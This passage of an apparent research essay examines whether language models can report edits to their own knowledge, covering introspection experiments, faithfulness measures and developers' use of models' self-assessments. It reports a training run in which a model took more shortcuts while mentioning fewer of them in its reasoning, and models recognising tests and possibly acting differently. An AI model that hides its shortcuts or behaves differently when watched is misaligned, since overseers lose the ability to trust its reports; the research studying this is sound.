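A model can falsely deny a change for two reasons. In a failure of access, information about the change never reaches the computation that produces the answer. This probably happens when a model with the Darrieux edit is asked "Has anyone changed any of your knowledge?", because the edit adds almost nothing until her name appears. In a failure of expression, the information reaches the later layers, but training has shaped what the model says about it.

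The injection experiments show signs of the second kind. Lederman and Mahowald measured the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" at each layer of two large models. In the middle layers, an injection often made this ratio 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without one. Late layers then suppressed this increase.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who found the same pattern in a smaller model, suggest three possible causes:

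- Training on human feedback may penalise a model for claiming unusual abilities.
- The text a model first learns from may contain few AI systems that can introspect, which makes such a claim an unlikely continuation.
- The question may be so unfamiliar that the model falls back on a cautious "no".

They tested none of these directly. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives some support to the first. In that paper, finetuning models to prefer responses that affirm having thoughts and internal states over responses that deny it substantially increased detection. A model trained this way might also claim to detect more than it can, so any such gain needs to be reported with the number of false alarms.

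An inaccurate report may mean that a model lacks access to information about the edit, or that it has the information but doesn't report it. The remedies differ, because rewarding a model for candour can't help if it has no information to report. The single vector that Shenoy and colleagues trained suggests a way to tell the two cases apart. If a change that small, applied equally to every model, makes reports about unfamiliar edits more accurate, the models already had the information. If no change helps, the models more likely lack access to it, though researchers may just not have found the right change.

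### When training acts on the report itself

The clearest recent case of training that changed what a model disclosed comes from Google, and it concerns the model's conduct rather than its factual knowledge. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

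During training, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the decline.

If the signs rose in proportion to the shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. An overseer who judged the model by how often it mentioned shortcuts would have seen an improvement, from 89 to 80, even though the model was taking more shortcuts and leaving more of them unmentioned.

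The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so the penalty weakened this evidence but did not eliminate it. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

Training could affect reports about edited knowledge in the same way. A developer might correct thousands of facts, find that users dislike replies such as "my information on this may have been changed", and train the model to stop giving them, even though the edits would remain. If the developer rewarded these replies instead, the model could learn to add them to every answer. In either case, the reports would reflect what the developer rewarded more than the edits to the weights.

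### Do the report and the behaviour share a cause?

If training can change a model's report without changing the behaviour it describes, an overseer would want to know whether the report and the behaviour still depend on the same thing inside the model. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* proposes a way to measure this without relying on the report's content.

The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. One character, Gregor Samsa, chooses between washing machines according to five features, such as noise and price, each with a randomly generated weight. The model learned only from examples of choices and was never shown the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it how heavily it had weighted each feature. They scored faithfulness as the correlation between the weights it reported and the weights inferred from its choices.

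Early in training, the model already chose well (a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights), but its faithfulness was only 0.25. Later, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The researchers then trained 32 pairs of small adapters. Both adapters in a pair learned the same new character from the same data, but one was added to the early version of the model and the other to the late version. All 64 chose well, but only the 32 on the late version reported faithfully.

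For every adapter, the researchers estimated how much each part contributed to the choices and to the reports, then computed the cosine similarity between the two sets of scores. It averaged 0.34 for the faithful adapters and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. Reports depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices also depended most on layer 38 in the faithful group, but they depended most on layer 49 in the unfaithful group. The unfaithful group's reports may therefore have relied on a layer where the preferences weren't stored.

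That would be a failure of access. Another experiment suggests a way to repair such a failure. When the researchers trained all 40 layers of the smaller Qwen3-14B, it learned to choose well but not to report faithfully. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more faithful, even without any training to report. The researchers suspect that preferences stored in early enough layers are available to the layers that put things into words. This fits the conjecture that AlphaEdit's edits did better on judgement tests than RLEdit's and UltraEdit's because AlphaEdit changed earlier layers.

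The measure is not ready to be used as a test for an individual model. Scores varied a lot within the faithful group, with a standard deviation of 0.26, compared with 0.10 in the unfaithful group. If the scores in both groups were normally distributed, a randomly chosen faithful adapter would outscore a randomly chosen unfaithful one about 82% of the time. The researchers say that their method can distinguish between groups but not between individual models, and that a low score is not strong evidence of an unfaithful report.

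The measure might be detecting some other effect of longer training, because every faithful adapter was applied to the late version of the model and every unfaithful one to the early version. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the 100 characters within the early version alone. Characters with higher similarity got more faithful reports, but the correlation was only 0.20, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero.

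The method, which gradually turns up an adapter's contribution from zero, could still be worth trying on knowledge edits. A researcher could do the same with the matrix that ROME adds for Darrieux. If the same parts of that matrix drove both the answer "English" and the model's stated confidence in it, the confidence would more plausibly depend on the edited fact. An overseer who suspects an unknown change couldn't do this without the original weights, because they couldn't separate the change from the rest of the model.

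### How developers used models' statements in 2026

Developers already ask models to comment on assessments of their own safety. Anthropic included reviews by its model, Claude, in a 2026 alignment assessment and in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). The *Risk Report*'s argument about misalignment rests on eight numbered claims. Claude's review is not one of them and appears in a separate section after the overall assessment of risk. A review like this can be useful even if the model has no special knowledge of itself, because the model can find gaps in a written argument as any other careful reader can.

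A model may not mention that it recognises a test, so Anthropic looked for signs of this inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the company did this for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice by the model. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

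cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, in size or even in direction. The objection matters for self-reports too. If a model answers questions about itself differently when it recognises a test, an error rate measured in tests may not hold in ordinary use.

### Cheap leads, or no evidence yet?

Some researchers think self-reports are worth improving as a guide to what to investigate. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* argues that models able to introspect could report their beliefs, goals and uncertainties, which would spare researchers from working these out from the weights. Asking a model also takes very little effort. In the illustrative example, an overseer who inspected only the models that reported a change would find an altered one about once in every ten inspections, compared with once in twenty when picking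 at random.

Sceptics would give a report no weight until someone has validated it. The overseer in the example would miss 335 of the 500 altered models, and would know the error rates only because the example supplies them. If edited models did no better than those in Ferrara's experiments, whose stated answers were no better than guessing, a report of change would leave the probability that a model had been altered at 5%, and inspecting the models that reported a change would be no better than picking models at random. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* similarly argues that researchers can't validate internal measures without some setting where they know the truth.

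The sceptics currently have the better case about reports of change, because nobody knows the relevant error rates. It may still be reasonable to inspect a model because it reports a change, since an unnecessary inspection usually does little harm, but a report of no change is not a good reason to skip an inspection. Reports about the fact itself are more useful because overseers can immediately compare them with the model's behaviour.

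Knowledge edits are an unusually good way to measure the missing rates, because the researcher makes the change and knows exactly what it was. If the true rates were near 33% and 16%, about 100 altered and 100 unaltered models would usually be enough to tell the two rates apart. Each model should count once, however many questions it answers. The unaltered models would also have to differ from one another, for instance in their ordinary finetuning, because 100 identical copies of one model would count as one case.
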